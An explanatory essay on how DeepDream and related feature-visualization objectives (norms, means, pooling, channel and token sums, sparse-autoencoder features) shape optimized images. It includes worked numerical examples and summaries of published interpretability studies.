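According to the notebook, the objective is the L2 norm of a layer's activations, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The program never calculates this number. Gradient ascent needs only the derivative of the objective with respect to each activation, and for half the sum of squares that derivative is the activation itself:

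∂/∂aᵢ ½(a₁² + a₂² + …) = aᵢ.

One line of code therefore copies the layer's activations into the place where the backward pass reads the gradient. The derivative of the unsquared norm is aᵢ/‖a‖, which gives a gradient in the same direction, and the program rescales the gradient anyway.

The backward pass turns these values into a change to the image x:

gradient = Σ aᵢ · ∂aᵢ/∂x.

Each term is the gradient of an ordinary neuron objective, multiplied by that neuron's current activation. A neuron with activation 10 has ten times the weight of a neuron with activation 1, and a neuron with activation zero has no weight. The default target comes after the ReLU, so it has no negative activations. If the photograph doesn't activate a neuron, that neuron's pattern can appear only if changes made for other neurons happen to activate it.

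The default layer is inception_4c/output, called mixed4c in Lucid. For the notebook's example, a photograph of the sky measuring 1024 × 575 pixels, the layer has about 64 × 36 positions and 512 channels, or nearly 1.2 million neurons. Before each step, the program shifts the image randomly by up to 32 pixels along each axis, wrapping it around at the edges. It then scales the gradient so that colour values change by an average of 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 255, adds it to the image, undoes the shift and clips any values outside the scale.

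The program does this at four sizes, called octaves, each 1.4 times as large as the one before. The sky photograph starts at about 373 × 210 pixels. After ten steps, the program subtracts the shrunken photograph from the result, which leaves the new detail. It enlarges this detail, adds it to the next larger version of the photograph and takes ten more steps. By the end, patterns from the first round are about 2.7 times their original size. The 40 steps can change the average colour value by at most about 60, and every round brings back a clean copy of the photograph, so the original scene usually remains recognizable.

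### The feedback loop in a linear layer

Suppose the layer is linear, so that its activations are Ax for some matrix A. The forward pass calculates Ax and the backward pass multiplies the result by the transpose of A. A step of size ε is then

x ← x + ε · AᵀAx.

Any image is a sum of patterns that such a layer amplifies independently, the singular vectors of A. If the layer amplifies a pattern by a factor of σ, called its gain, each step multiplies the pattern's strength by 1 + εσ². Patterns with larger gains grow faster, and those the layer does not respond to have a gain of zero and do not grow. Repeating such a step and rescaling the image each time is power iteration, a standard way to find the pattern that a matrix amplifies most.

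On the ring with two channels, the squared gain was 36 for the flat image and 16 for the alternating one. Each step of size 0.05 therefore multiplies the flat pattern by 2.8 and the alternating pattern by 1.8. The table starts from an image in which the alternating pattern is ten times as strong as the flat one.

| Steps | Flat pattern | Alternating pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 32.4 |
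| 4 | 61.5 | 105 |
| 5 | 172 | 189 |
| 6 | 482 | 340 |
| 10 | 29,620 | 3,570 |

After two steps, the result is still mostly the starting image, and after five it is an almost even mixture. The flat pattern becomes the larger part only at the sixth step, so a shorter run would not show that the layer amplifies this pattern most.

*SpecFormer* (2024), a paper on making image classifiers more robust, states the general theorem. A random starting point contains some of the strongest pattern with probability 1, and the other patterns then fade geometrically relative to it. This takes longer when the two largest gains are closer together. The random start matters because a ring that contains only the alternating pattern has no flat component to amplify and will alternate forever.

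However, DeepDream's steps have a fixed size in pixel values, so they don't multiply the image by a fixed factor. As a pattern gets stronger, the same step becomes a smaller fraction of it, and the takeover slows down. The scores in *Deep Dream* (fchollet, 2016), an example for the Keras software library, fit this account. At the smallest of three scales, the score rises from 0.45 to 5.69 over 20 steps. The gain per step is 0.18 at first, 0.34 by the fifth increase and 0.22 at the end. A feedback loop should produce this early acceleration, but the network's nonlinearities could also contribute to the later slowdown.

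### How one photograph produces many patterns

If gradient ascent on the norm of a linear layer runs for long enough, a single pattern dominates the whole image. But DeepDream images contain different patterns in different places, such as a dog's face in one and a bird in another. Stopping the ascent early explains some of this variety, but the ReLUs also matter.

Take two neurons at the same position, each with a filter of length 1, and suppose the product of the two filters is −0.5. Strengthening either pattern then weakens the response to the other by half as much. Let the photograph activate the neurons at p = 3 and q = 2. With a step size of 0.5 and the DeepDream objective, each step does the following as long as both are active:

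p → p + 0.5 · (p − 0.5q)

q → q + 0.5 · (q − 0.5p)

After one step the activations are 4 and 2.25, and after four they are 10.8 and 1.4. The fifth step pushes q below zero, so the ReLU switches that neuron off, and from then on only the first pattern grows. Elsewhere in the photograph, the two neurons might start at 2 and 3, and the second pattern would grow instead. The final picture therefore contains both patterns, and small differences in the photograph determine where each one appears.

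This fits what Mordvintsev and colleagues saw. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. Presumably, a horizon initially activates tower detectors slightly more than leaves do.

The "caricatures" in Mahendran and Vedaldi's *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) also start from a photograph and use its positive activations as weights, but the weights stay fixed for the whole run. In the example, they would remain 3 and 2. Each step would add 1 to p and 0.25 to q, giving 8 and 3.25 after five steps, so neither pattern would eliminate the other. Even so, caricatures of a red fox from the last layers of a VGG network had several extra fox heads in the background. New objects can therefore appear even when the weights are not updated at every step.

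The weights can also come from another picture. In one example, the DeepDream notebook uses a photograph of flowers as a guide. For each position in the image, the program finds the position in the guide whose activations match best (the largest dot product) and uses those activations as weights. The notebook presents this as a way to counter the ordinary objective's tendency to repeat the same few patterns.

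### When the starting image stops mattering

The notebook ends its main demonstration with a loop that feeds the program its own output. After each complete run, the loop enlarges the picture by about 5 percent, crops it to the original size and starts again, to produce 100 frames in total. According to the notebook, the original image eventually becomes irrelevant, and even random noise would work as a starting point.

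Power iteration is one possible explanation, since 100 runs take 4,000 steps and any initial lead can disappear in that time. But the zoom would also remove the original, even if the program drew nothing. Each enlargement keeps the middle 95 percent of the picture's width, and 0.95⁹⁹ is about 0.006, so the last frame corresponds to a patch of the sky photograph about six pixels wide. The remark therefore doesn't apply to a single run, where the photograph returns at every scale.

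According to the notebook, some patterns appear more often than others, which hints at "basins of attraction", groups of starting points that lead to the same result. A linear layer has only one such result, apart from a change of sign, unless there is a tie. Competing ReLU neurons explain several recurring patterns more easily, as in the example where a start of 3 and 2 leads to one pattern and a start of 2 and 3 leads to the other.

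*Inceptionism* describes images grown from random noise as purely the result of the network. This is true in that no photograph contributed to them, but the noise can still affect which patterns become dominant. *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) fed only random noise to a vision transformer, an image network that relies mainly on attention rather than convolution. Using a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into separate features, it found mostly simple or repeating patterns in the early layers and coherent, high-level concepts in the later ones. If convolutional networks behave similarly, random noise already contains faint traces of animals or buildings for DeepDream to amplify.

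### Norm or mean

*TensorFlow Tutorial #14* warns that "DeepDream" covers many variations of the technique. Some of these are equivalent. The TensorFlow notebook by Mordvintsev that izgzhen copied maximizes the mean of the squared activations in mixed4c. When the steps are normalized, this gives the same result as maximizing the L2 norm or the sum of squares.

The example by fchollet combines the mean squares of four layers of InceptionV3, with weights from 1 to 2.5. It leaves out the two outermost rows and columns of neurons on each side to avoid border artefacts. The missing square root matters here because a layer with strong activations contributes more to the gradient than it would if the program added up norms.

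Other versions do not square the activations. The code in TensorFlow's *DeepDream* tutorial takes the mean of the activations in each of two InceptionV3 layers and adds the two means. In Salesforce's *Feature visualization (Tensorflow)*, a tutorial for the OmniXAI library, the "layer" objective is the average output of a VGG16 layer. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) likewise describes DeepDream's objective as a sum over rows, columns and channels. The Xplique library's documentation page, also called *Feature Visualization*, lists "magnitude", the mean of the absolute values, as the default and "mean" as the alternative. The two are equal after a ReLU, because no activation is negative.

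| Version | Quantity to maximize | Weight of each activation in the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* | L2 norm | Proportional to the activation |
| *Feature Visualization* (2017) | Sum of squares | Proportional to the activation |
| fchollet | Weighted mean squares of four layers | Proportional to the activation, within each layer |
| TensorFlow | Sum of the means of two layers | Equal within each layer |
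| Salesforce | Mean | Equal |
| Xplique, "magnitude" | Mean of absolute values | Equal in size, with the activation's sign |
| Xplique, "mean" | Mean | Equal |

The mean of a layer's activations is not a norm, because a norm is never negative and is zero only if every entry is zero. The mean of 3 and −3 is zero, and the mean of −1 and −1 is negative. If all activations are zero or above, the mean equals the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values, up to a constant factor. The original code uses the L2 norm instead.

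The L2 norm favors activation concentrated in a few neurons more than the L1 norm does. One neuron at 10 and nine at zero have the same mean as ten neurons at 1, but their squares sum to 100 rather than 10. The mean of a layer is the average of its channel objectives, so every channel has the same weight, however strongly the photograph activates it.

Before the ReLU, this can remove the feedback completely. On the ring, the summed outputs depend only on the total brightness, so ascent on the mean brightens the whole ring even if it starts out alternating. Ascent on the sum of squares first strengthens the alternation instead.

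After the ReLU, the starting image matters for the mean as well, because it determines which neurons are active. But a small lead doesn't turn into a large one so easily. With equal weights of 1, each step in the two-neuron example adds 0.25 to both activations:

| Weights | Start | After five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Current activations (DeepDream) | 3 and 2 | 15.8 and 0 |
| Activations of the starting photograph (caricature) | 3 and 2 | 8 and 3.25 |
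| All equal (mean) | 3 and 2 | 4.25 and 3.25 |

This suggests that the mean should blend patterns more in one place, while the L2 norm should produce more of a patchwork. None of these tutorials tests this prediction by running both objectives on the same photograph. TensorFlow's DeepDream pictures of a labrador have the familiar style even without the square, which suggests that the square is not essential for it.

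Equal weights also don't give the channels equal influence on the pixels. Making all of a channel's activations 1.5 times as large multiplies its contribution to the mean by 1.5 and its contribution to the sum of squares by 2.25. A channel's arbitrary scale affects both objectives, but squaring increases the effect. TensorFlow divides by the number of activations in each layer to prevent a large layer from outweighing a small one, but this doesn't correct for a layer whose activations are stronger.

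### Power iteration on real layers

A small change to a photograph has an almost linear effect on a layer, even though a deep network is not linear. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, used this to search for a single faint pattern that would disturb a chosen layer as much as possible when added to any of 64 photographs. The matrix describing the linear effect would have taken up roughly 30 terabytes, so they used forward and backward passes to calculate the matrix products that power iteration needs.

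Khrulkov and Oseledets's method generalizes power iteration in two ways. It limits the largest change to any pixel instead of the sum of the squared changes, and it measures the layer's response with an adjustable exponent q. With q = 2, each neuron's weight is proportional to its response, as in DeepDream. With q = 1, all neurons that respond have equal weight, as with the mean of absolute values. They mostly used q = 10, which makes the weight proportional to the ninth power of the response, so a neuron that responds twice as strongly as another gets 512 times the weight.

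The method produced images with regular visual patterns for layers of VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet50. Khrulkov and Oseledets found some of them surprisingly similar to the pictures of GoogLeNet's edge-detecting first layer in *Feature Visualization*. When they varied q between 1 and 5 for an early layer of VGG-19, larger values gave clearer edge-like patterns. Favouring the strongest responses seems to sharpen the result, at least in this layer.

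One of these patterns, from the same layer, changed VGG-19's prediction for 60 percent of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, although it changed no colour value by more than 10 out of 255. It also changed 60 percent of VGG-16's predictions, while the best pattern calculated from VGG-16 itself changed 52 percent. The early layers of different networks therefore seem to be most sensitive to some of the same textures.

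This is useful evidence because the method was designed to attack classifiers and isn't a version of DeepDream. It uses no octaves or random shifts, yet maximizing a layer's response still produced texture. The similarity to feature visualizations is only a visual impression, though. A pattern that has to work on 64 unrelated photographs also can't depend much on the content of any of them, which favours generic textures over objects. And because the calculation treats the network as linear around each photograph, it can't reproduce the way DeepDream gradually turns a cloud into a bird. The result supports the idea that a layer's strongest patterns look like textures, particularly near the input, but it doesn't explain why animals appear in DeepDream images.

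### What a layer image reveals

The choice of layer affects the picture. In *Inceptionism*, lower layers add strokes and simple ornaments, while higher layers add complex features or whole objects. The notebook's contrasting example, inception_3b/5x5_reduce, is an earlier part of GoogLeNet. It enhances edges and textures and makes the sky look like an impressionist painting. Mahendran and Vedaldi's fox shows a similar progression in a different network. The first block of layers only intensified the colours. The second convolution brought out long, straight structures, the fourth brought out round ones, and the fifth exaggerated the fox's head.

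A layer image can therefore give a quick impression of how complex a layer's features are, without hundreds of channel images. The size of the patterns is less informative because it depends on the octaves. TensorFlow recommends using octaves partly because all the patterns otherwise seem to have the same granularity.

The pictures also reflect the training data. Mordvintsev and colleagues attributed the animals in their clouds to the network having been trained mostly on images of animals. A GoogLeNet trained on Places, MIT's collection of scene photographs, instead produced buildings and landscapes, even when the starting image was random noise. The two networks have the same basic architecture, so the difference most plausibly comes from their training.

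Mordvintsev's TensorFlow notebook uses a GoogLeNet from a separate training run on ImageNet, and he warns that the results may differ from those of the original code. Dogs and other animals still dominate the images, which he attributes to the nature of ImageNet. More than a hundred of the 1,000 categories in the ImageNet contest are dog breeds, so the network needs many features to tell dogs apart. The general subject of a dream can thus stay the same between two training runs even if the details vary.

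But a layer image can leave out features that the layer has learned. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows channels for wheels and houses in mixed4c, the same layer that fills Mordvintsev's photograph with dog-like creatures. A feature may be missing from a dream because the photograph never activated it, because another feature suppressed it or because its channel has a small scale. Looking at the channel images or feeding the network photographs of wheels would be a better way to check whether the layer has a wheel detector.

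### Which channel drew what

At each step, the gradient is a sum over all the channels and positions in the layer. The program adds only this total to the image, so the finished picture doesn't show what each channel or position contributed. A dog's face in a cloud could come from one channel that detects faces or from several that detect eyes, fur and snouts.

With only two channels, a user can work this out by comparison. In a notebook, Mordvintsev shows separate pictures for channels 65 and 139 of a layer in mixed4d, then adds their objectives, and comments that such sums often give a mixture of the two patterns. There are far too many possible combinations of 512 channels to compare by eye.

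Feeding the finished image back into the network gives a partial answer. The feature maps show which channels are active at the dog's face, but some of these may respond to the face without having helped to create it. A more direct method would be to run a separate backward pass for each channel at each step, keeping that channel's activations and setting the others to zero. These separate gradients add up exactly to the full gradient. For mixed4c, this would take up to 512 backward passes per step, or 20,480 for the 40 steps of a default run.

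Even this record would not completely separate the channels' effects, because each step depends on the image left by earlier ones. A channel for straight edges might produce the outline that first activates a channel for towers, which then produces most of the tower. A user could test whether the edge channel was necessary by setting its weight to zero from the start, rerunning the program with the same random shifts, and checking whether the tower still appears.

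## Outputs that have no position: classes, pooled features and tokens

A classifier's final outputs have no positions, unlike the layers DeepDream works on. GoogLeNet gives each image a single score for "beacon", ImageNet's category for lighthouses, so a user who maximizes that score doesn't need to choose an x and y or set up a sum over positions. In many networks, the score already includes such a sum, because the network averages over positions just before it classifies.

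### A class score as a channel objective

Global average pooling replaces each channel of the last convolutional layer with its mean over all positions. A linear layer then multiplies each mean by a weight, adds up the products and adds a bias. Let a[p, z] be the activation of channel z at position p, N the number of positions, and w[z] and b the weights and bias for one class. The class score is

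s = b + Σ_z w[z] · (1/N) Σ_p a[p, z]

= (1/N) Σ_p ( b + Σ_z w[z] · a[p, z] ).

The two lines are equal because pooling and the linear layer only multiply and add, so their order doesn't matter. The expression in brackets is a local class score, which a 1 × 1 convolution with weights w and bias b would output at position p. Maximizing the class score is therefore the same as maximizing the mean of one extra channel, measured before any ReLU. In GoogLeNet, this channel has 7 × 7 = 49 neurons and its filter has 1,024 weights.

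*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) uses the identity without the bias to map where in a photograph a network's evidence for a class lies. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) includes the bias and treats the image as a bag of positions, where a training label applies to the whole bag and not to any single position. This is called multiple-instance learning.

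Because the class score is a channel mean, repetition can raise it in the same way. Suppose a lighthouse produces a local score of 20 at four of the 49 positions and the rest of the image scores zero. The class score is then 80/49 ≈ 1.6. Six lighthouses that don't interfere with each other would score 9.8. Local scores can also be negative. If an empty background has negative scores, it lowers the mean, and the ascent can raise the class score by filling it.

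Max pooling keeps only each channel's largest activation, so five more identical lighthouses would not change the result. Zhou and colleagues used this contrast to argue that average pooling encourages a network to find the whole extent of an object, while max pooling encourages it to find one distinctive part. When they trained a modified GoogLeNet both ways, the classification errors were nearly the same (35.0 percent with average pooling and 35.6 percent with max pooling). The error in locating objects, counting the five most likely classes, was 43.0 percent with average pooling and 45.3 percent with max pooling. The difference in localization is small, and they didn't compare optimized images from the two networks.

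The lighthouse example assumes that each copy affects only a few positions. In GoogLeNet's last layer every receptive field is wider than the canvas, so one lighthouse could in principle raise all 49 local scores, and a second would add little. Karjauv's measurements suggest that this doesn't usually happen in convolutional networks. In ResNet-50, only 34.5 percent of ImageNet validation images had at least one position outside the object's bounding box where the correct class had the highest local score. In two networks that use attention, which lets distant parts of the image exchange information, the figure was about 90 percent. It fell to between 35 and 38 percent when the object was covered, so most of that background evidence had come from the object itself.

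The average can also hide a single small object. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them, ResNet-50 classified 7.2 percent correctly, but the correct class ranked first at one or more positions in 38.9 percent. Some of these matches are probably luck, because each photograph has many positions and a match at any of them counts.

Networks that use the same pooling can still produce different amounts of repetition. Zhu and Cangelosi maximized class scores in three convolutional networks that all use global average pooling. MobileNet's images contained clusters of ladybirds or butterflies, InceptionV3's were more coherent, and ResNet50V2's had sharply separated shapes. They attribute MobileNet's clusters to its reliance on local features, which is plausible, but the networks also differ in many other ways.

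### Fully connected layers repeat objects too

AlexNet and VGG don't pool in this way. AlexNet flattens its last grid, with 6 × 6 positions and 256 channels, into a list of 9,216 numbers. Each output of the next layer has a separate weight for every number in the list:

s = b + Σ_p Σ_z w[p, z] · a[p, z].

The weights now depend on p, so such a network could learn to respond most strongly to one lighthouse in the middle of the image. If repetition came only from pooling, its class images should show single objects.

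*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) describes earlier images with several ostrich heads and no bodies, or eyes without faces. The researchers worked with CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet. Even when they started from real photographs of ostriches, the result contained more than one ostrich. When they started from a picture of a fish and optimized for the class "reel", the optimization added more fish instead of a fishing reel.

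Their explanation is that an optimization step can raise the ostrich score by intensifying the ostriches already in the image or by drawing new fragments of ostrich elsewhere. The gradient combines both kinds of change in one number per pixel and colour, so an optimizer that follows it can't make the first kind without the second.

The training data probably explains why a new head in the corner should raise the score even though the corner has its own weights. Photographs show ostriches in many parts of the frame, so the weights at different positions have to do similar jobs. If they were identical, the formula would match the one for pooling, apart from a constant factor. An experiment by Zhou and colleagues fits this explanation. They replaced VGG's fully connected layers with an extra convolution and global average pooling, and the classification error rose only from 31.2 to 33.4 percent.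 In AlexNet it rose from 42.6 to 44.9 percent after they had added two more convolutional layers to compensate. Shared weights could evidently do most of what the position-specific weights did, although the replacement also changed the number of layers and parameters.

Nguyen and colleagues also noticed that images for convolutional layers often show a single centred object, while those for fully connected layers more often show several. They made the convolutional images the size of the receptive field, which leaves little room for a second copy of the object. Images for outputs that depend on the whole grid have room for several copies.

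### Center-biased regularization

Nguyen and colleagues tried to suppress the extra objects with center-biased regularization. They had noticed that heavy smoothing tends to produce one blurry object in the middle of the image, so their method starts with such a blur and then sharpens it, giving the central pixels more optimization steps than those near the edge.

Each iteration takes a gradient step and then replaces the image with a similar but smoother one. There are five phases:

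- Phases 1 to 3 last 150 iterations each. The smoothing gets weaker from phase to phase, and the step size falls from 11 to 6 to 1. The canvas grows from 227 to 272 to 327 pixels, but the network always receives a 227-pixel patch, whose centre must lie within a small square in the middle of the canvas.
- Phase 4 lasts 30 iterations and changes only the middle of the image, using the central 127 × 127 pixels of the gradient.
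- Phase 5 lasts 10 iterations and lets the patch come from anywhere on the canvas, so that the edges don't look much blurrier than the centre.

The order matters because the first phase determines what the object is and where it appears. Once the image is sharp enough for a new milk can to form near the edge, the steps are too small to produce one easily.

The resulting images have far fewer duplicated fragments, judging by eye. Nguyen and colleagues state that the method is "not guaranteed to produce a single object only". It biases the optimization towards the centre but doesn't change how the class score is computed, so a second object may still raise the score.

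A single milk can in such an image is therefore no evidence that the network responds more strongly to one can than to several. The same paper sorts the training photographs of a class into ten groups and starts one run from the average of 15 similar photographs in each group. For the bell pepper class, some of the resulting images show one pepper and others show two or many. Most of the averages already suggest a central object, and adding the center bias to these runs did not substantially improve the results.

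### Patch tokens as positions

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token, so its tokens form a grid similar to that of a convolutional layer. With 16-pixel patches, a 224-pixel image gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens, the same as the number of positions in mixed4a. Each block of the network first passes information between tokens through attention, then applies the same feed-forward layer to every token separately. An entry of the list, taken across all tokens, therefore corresponds to a channel, and that entry in one token corresponds to a neuron. Most vision transformers also have a class token, which belongs to no patch and supplies the input to the final classification.

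Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, maximize the sum of one entry over all the patches,

Σ_p f[p, i],

which is the channel objective in a different architecture. They run 400 steps of Adam, each on eight randomly altered copies of the image, with shifts of up to 32 pixels, changes of colour and added noise that fades to zero by the end.

The choice of entry strongly affected how legible the images were. In ViT-B/16, a token has 768 entries through most of a block, but the feed-forward layer temporarily expands it to 3,072. Images for the expanded entries were legible, while those for the keys, queries and values, the 768-entry lists used in attention, were mostly fine-grained noise. Ghiasi and colleagues suspect that the shorter lists have to pack several concepts into each entry.

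In practice, tokens stay local, so the analogy with positions holds even though attention gives every token access to the entire image from the first block on. For example, one entry in the fifth block seems to respond to gravel. In a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, it is active at the patches with gravel but not at those with the lizard. Summing such an entry over all patches therefore favors an image covered in gravel, as summing a channel over all positions would in a convolutional network.

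The last block is different because, after it, each token contains roughly the information needed to classify the whole image. The classification layer normally uses the class token, and it classified 84.2 percent of ImageNet validation images correctly that way. When Ghiasi and colleagues applied it to single patch tokens without retraining, its accuracy averaged 75.8 percent and reached 80.2 percent at the best patch position. They compare the block to a learned form of average pooling. Neuron and channel objectives should therefore be nearly equivalent there, since the sum of 196 almost identical numbers is about 196 times one of them. The pooling identity doesn't carry over exactly, because attention computes its weights from the image. It is exact for transformers that average their final tokens and apply a linear layer to the result, which Karjauv also covers.

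Zhu and Cangelosi also visualized ViT-B/16. They select one of the 768 entries and "aggregate" it across all tokens, but don't specify how. A sum and a mean would again give the same image, but a maximum could give a different one. Their images show dots, stripes and fabric-like textures in the first two layers and more complex arrangements by the fifth. This agrees with a remark by Ghiasi and colleagues that such entries still give roughly meaningful images in early layers and become entangled later. The class images from the same transformer were diffuse, without clear boundaries.

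In one case the repetition itself may be the feature. Ghiasi and colleagues optimized an image for an entry in a CLIP model, which learns from pictures paired with captions, and got a crowd of people. The photographs that activated the entry most showed many copies of other things, so it seems to respond to many similar objects. A summed objective tends to produce repetition whether or not a feature requires it, so the researchers couldn't have told from the optimized image alone whether this one did.

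### Sparse-autoencoder features

Recent work often visualizes sparse autoencoder features instead of single channels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on a layer's activations. The user must choose whether to pool over positions before or after computing the features.

The autoencoder in *SALVE* takes the 512 channel means after global average pooling for ResNet-18, and the class token for a vision transformer. The encoder is linear, so for ResNet-18 the identity applies with the encoder's weights in place of the class weights, and each feature is the mean of a local feature over all positions. Maximizing the "golf ball" feature turned noise first into circular shapes and then into objects with the dimpled texture of golf balls.

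Many autoencoders apply a ReLU after the linear step, so it matters whether pooling happens before or after the autoencoder. If pooling comes first, negative local values still lower the feature's activation, so the objective should favour an image without gaps. If the autoencoder runs at each position separately, the ReLU sets those values to zero before the average, so the image can contain strong, separate copies. The same difference arises when a channel is measured before or after its ReLU.

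Averaging over all tokens afterwards gives a tiny value when a feature activates at only a few patches of an image, as with the single ear in mixed4a. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that features from early layers often activate this sparsely, sometimes at just one patch. An image that maximizes the mean would contain far more of the pattern than the photographs do. The paper illustrates these features with individual patches from a dataset, because whole photographs are uninformative.

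*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) learns features that several networks share and optimizes a separate image for each network, targeting the same feature. It describes the objective as the activation of concept k in model i for a given image, which doesn't specify how to combine activations across tokens. Using an average in one network and a maximum in another could produce different images of the same concept, which would affect the comparison between networks.

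### Mixing the maximum and the mean

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, combine the two kinds of pooling. They study a convolutional version of DINOv3, a network trained on images without labels. The layer they chose has 16 × 16 positions and 768 channels, and a variant of a sparse autoencoder gives each feature an activation A[p] at every position. The score of a feature is

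s = 0.3 · max_p A[p] + 0.7 · (1/256) Σ_p max(0, A[p]).

The first term resembles a neuron objective whose position can move, and the second is a channel objective after a ReLU. According to the paper, the mixture is more stable than the maximum alone and helps suppress repetitive textures.

In the mixture's gradient, the most active position has a weight of 0.3 + 0.7/256 ≈ 0.303, and every other active position has a weight of 0.0027. Strengthening the best copy of a feature therefore raises the score about 110 times as much as strengthening any other copy by the same amount. Repetition still raises the score, since a feature with an activation of 16 at one position and zero elsewhere scores 4.8, and one with 16 everywhere scores 16. With the mean alone, the ratio would be 256 to 1 instead of about 3 to 1. The paper's ablations vary the layer, the image generator and the strength of the guidance,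 but not the proportions of the mixture, so the mixture's effect on repetition is plausible but unmeasured.

The method, EnergyDPS, also replaces ordinary gradient ascent with a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into a realistic picture in many small steps. At each step, it pushes the image in the direction that raises the score s, unless s is already above a set limit. The aim is to sample natural-looking images with high scores rather than find the single highest-scoring image.

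Zhou and colleagues compared this with MACO (magnitude-constrained optimization, 2023) and DiffExplainer, which optimizes the text prompt of an image generator. For 100 randomly chosen features, they tuned each method to reach similar scores. In a blinded study, four people and two AI models looked at four images for each feature and method, described what the images had in common and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of image quality.

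| Method | Mean score s | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Four people | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.79 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.88 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

The column for the four raters shows the average of their individual ratings. The paper's summary gives 1.92, 1.95 and 2.92, which doesn't match those ratings, but EnergyDPS ranks first in both. The raters disagreed widely about the size of its lead. One gave MACO 2.77 and EnergyDPS 2.90, and another gave them 1.02 and 3.57.

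The lead over MACO probably comes from the generator, since MACO maximized the same mixed score. The generator was trained on ImageNet and nearly always produces images that look like photographs. With a generator trained only on faces, the QualiCLIP value fell from 0.58 to 0.48. The raters judged how clear the common theme was, not whether it correctly described the feature, and a good generator can make a wrong theme look clear.

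For one feature, EnergyDPS drew green surfaces and tennis court lines at low scores, often without a ball. At high scores, the images consistently contained a tennis ball, while the surroundings varied more. A court can activate many positions weakly and a ball can activate a few strongly, so a researcher might well have named this feature differently depending on whether its activations were pooled by mean or by maximum.

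## What the images do and do not show about a feature

The number of copies of a pattern in a channel image depends on the objective, the size of the canvas and the random transformations, as well as on the feature. An image that repeats one pattern from edge to edge therefore doesn't establish that the channel detects a texture, nor does an image of one dog's head establish that it detects dogs' heads.

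A single neuron for a texture feature responds more strongly the more of its receptive field the pattern covers, and the pattern's exact arrangement hardly matters. A neuron for an object or shape feature responds to certain parts in a certain arrangement, and one copy in the right place is enough to activate it.

### Two channels with the same best image

Suppose a layer checks 20 positions around a ring for curls of hair. Its output m[p] is 1 if there is a curl at position p and 0 if there isn't. In the next layer, a "curl" channel copies this output, so c[p] = m[p]. A "curly hair" channel adds up the outputs at five neighbouring positions:

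h[p] = m[p−2] + m[p−1] + m[p] + m[p+1] + m[p+2].

Summed over the ring, every curl counts five times in the second channel, so

Σ h[p] = 5 · Σ c[p].

The two channel objectives differ only by a constant factor. They rank all images in the same order, and a ring full of curls is best for both, although one channel detects single curls and the other detects curly hair. The activations of individual neurons do distinguish them:

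| Measurement | Curl channel | Curly hair channel |
|---|---|---|
| Channel sum, one curl | 1 | 5 |
| Channel sum, 20 curls | 20 | 100 |
| Most active neuron, one curl | 1 | 1 |
| Most active neuron, 20 curls | 1 | 5 |
| Curls needed to maximize one neuron | 1 | 5 |

Going from one curl to 20 multiplies each channel's summed activation by 20. The highest activation stays the same in the curl channel but rises fivefold in the curly hair channel. A researcher can make the same comparison in a real network, using the full channel image and a single copy cut out of it. The neuron objective provides a second check, since it would produce one curl for the curl channel and a patch of five for the curly hair channel.

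Both checks can give misleading results. A copy cut out of an image has new edges, which may activate the channel. In early layers, strong jitter can produce several copies in a neuron image even if one would be enough. Photographs and simple drawings avoid these two problems.

### A dog's head that was mostly fur

Channel 143 of mixed4a is an example of a texture that looks like an object. Its ordinary optimized image in *Feature Visualization* shows two eyes and edges that only curve downwards, so a viewer might conclude that the channel detects the tops of dogs' heads.

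To test this, Olah and colleagues optimized several images together and added a diversity term that rewards differences between them. For each image, the program computes a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels i and j is active at the same positions:

G[i, j] = Σ a[p, i] · a[p, j], summed over all positions p.

The diversity term is the negative cosine similarity between the images' Gram matrices, summed over all pairs of images. For example, with two channels and two positions, if one channel is active only on the left and the other only on the right, the Gram matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Swapping the two sides gives the same matrix, so the similarity is 1. If both channels are active only on the left, all four entries are 1 and the similarity to the first matrix is 0.71. The term therefore rewards new combinations of features but not moving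 the same features around the canvas.

Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards. The common element was fur. The photographs that activated the channel broadly confirmed this and included a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

If an image without eyes activates the channel about as strongly as one with them, eyes aren't necessary. Eyes that do appear prove little, because *Feature Visualization* warns that the diversity term can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes. The term also can't show whether the arrangement of the parts matters, since it doesn't reward new arrangements. The spoon is useful here because it has fur-like texture without a dog's head.

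### Curve detectors

The opposite mistake is to take a shape for a texture. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* describes mixed3b as a layer of complex textures, but the layer also contains channels that detect curves. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten of these channels, which have different preferred orientations. Optimized images for them always showed curves, even when the objective included a diversity term.

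But an optimized image shows only what activates a channel most, and the channel could respond more weakly to something else. Cammarata and colleagues therefore looked at how channel 379 responded to ImageNet images across its whole range of activations. They used crops the size of the receptive field, so each crop gave a single activation rather than an average over many positions.

Before the ReLU, the mean activation was about −200, and 11 percent of activations were positive. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the optimized image. Weakly positive activations came from imperfect curves, such as ones that were too flat. Activations near zero came mostly from straight lines or images without arcs. The most negative activations came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

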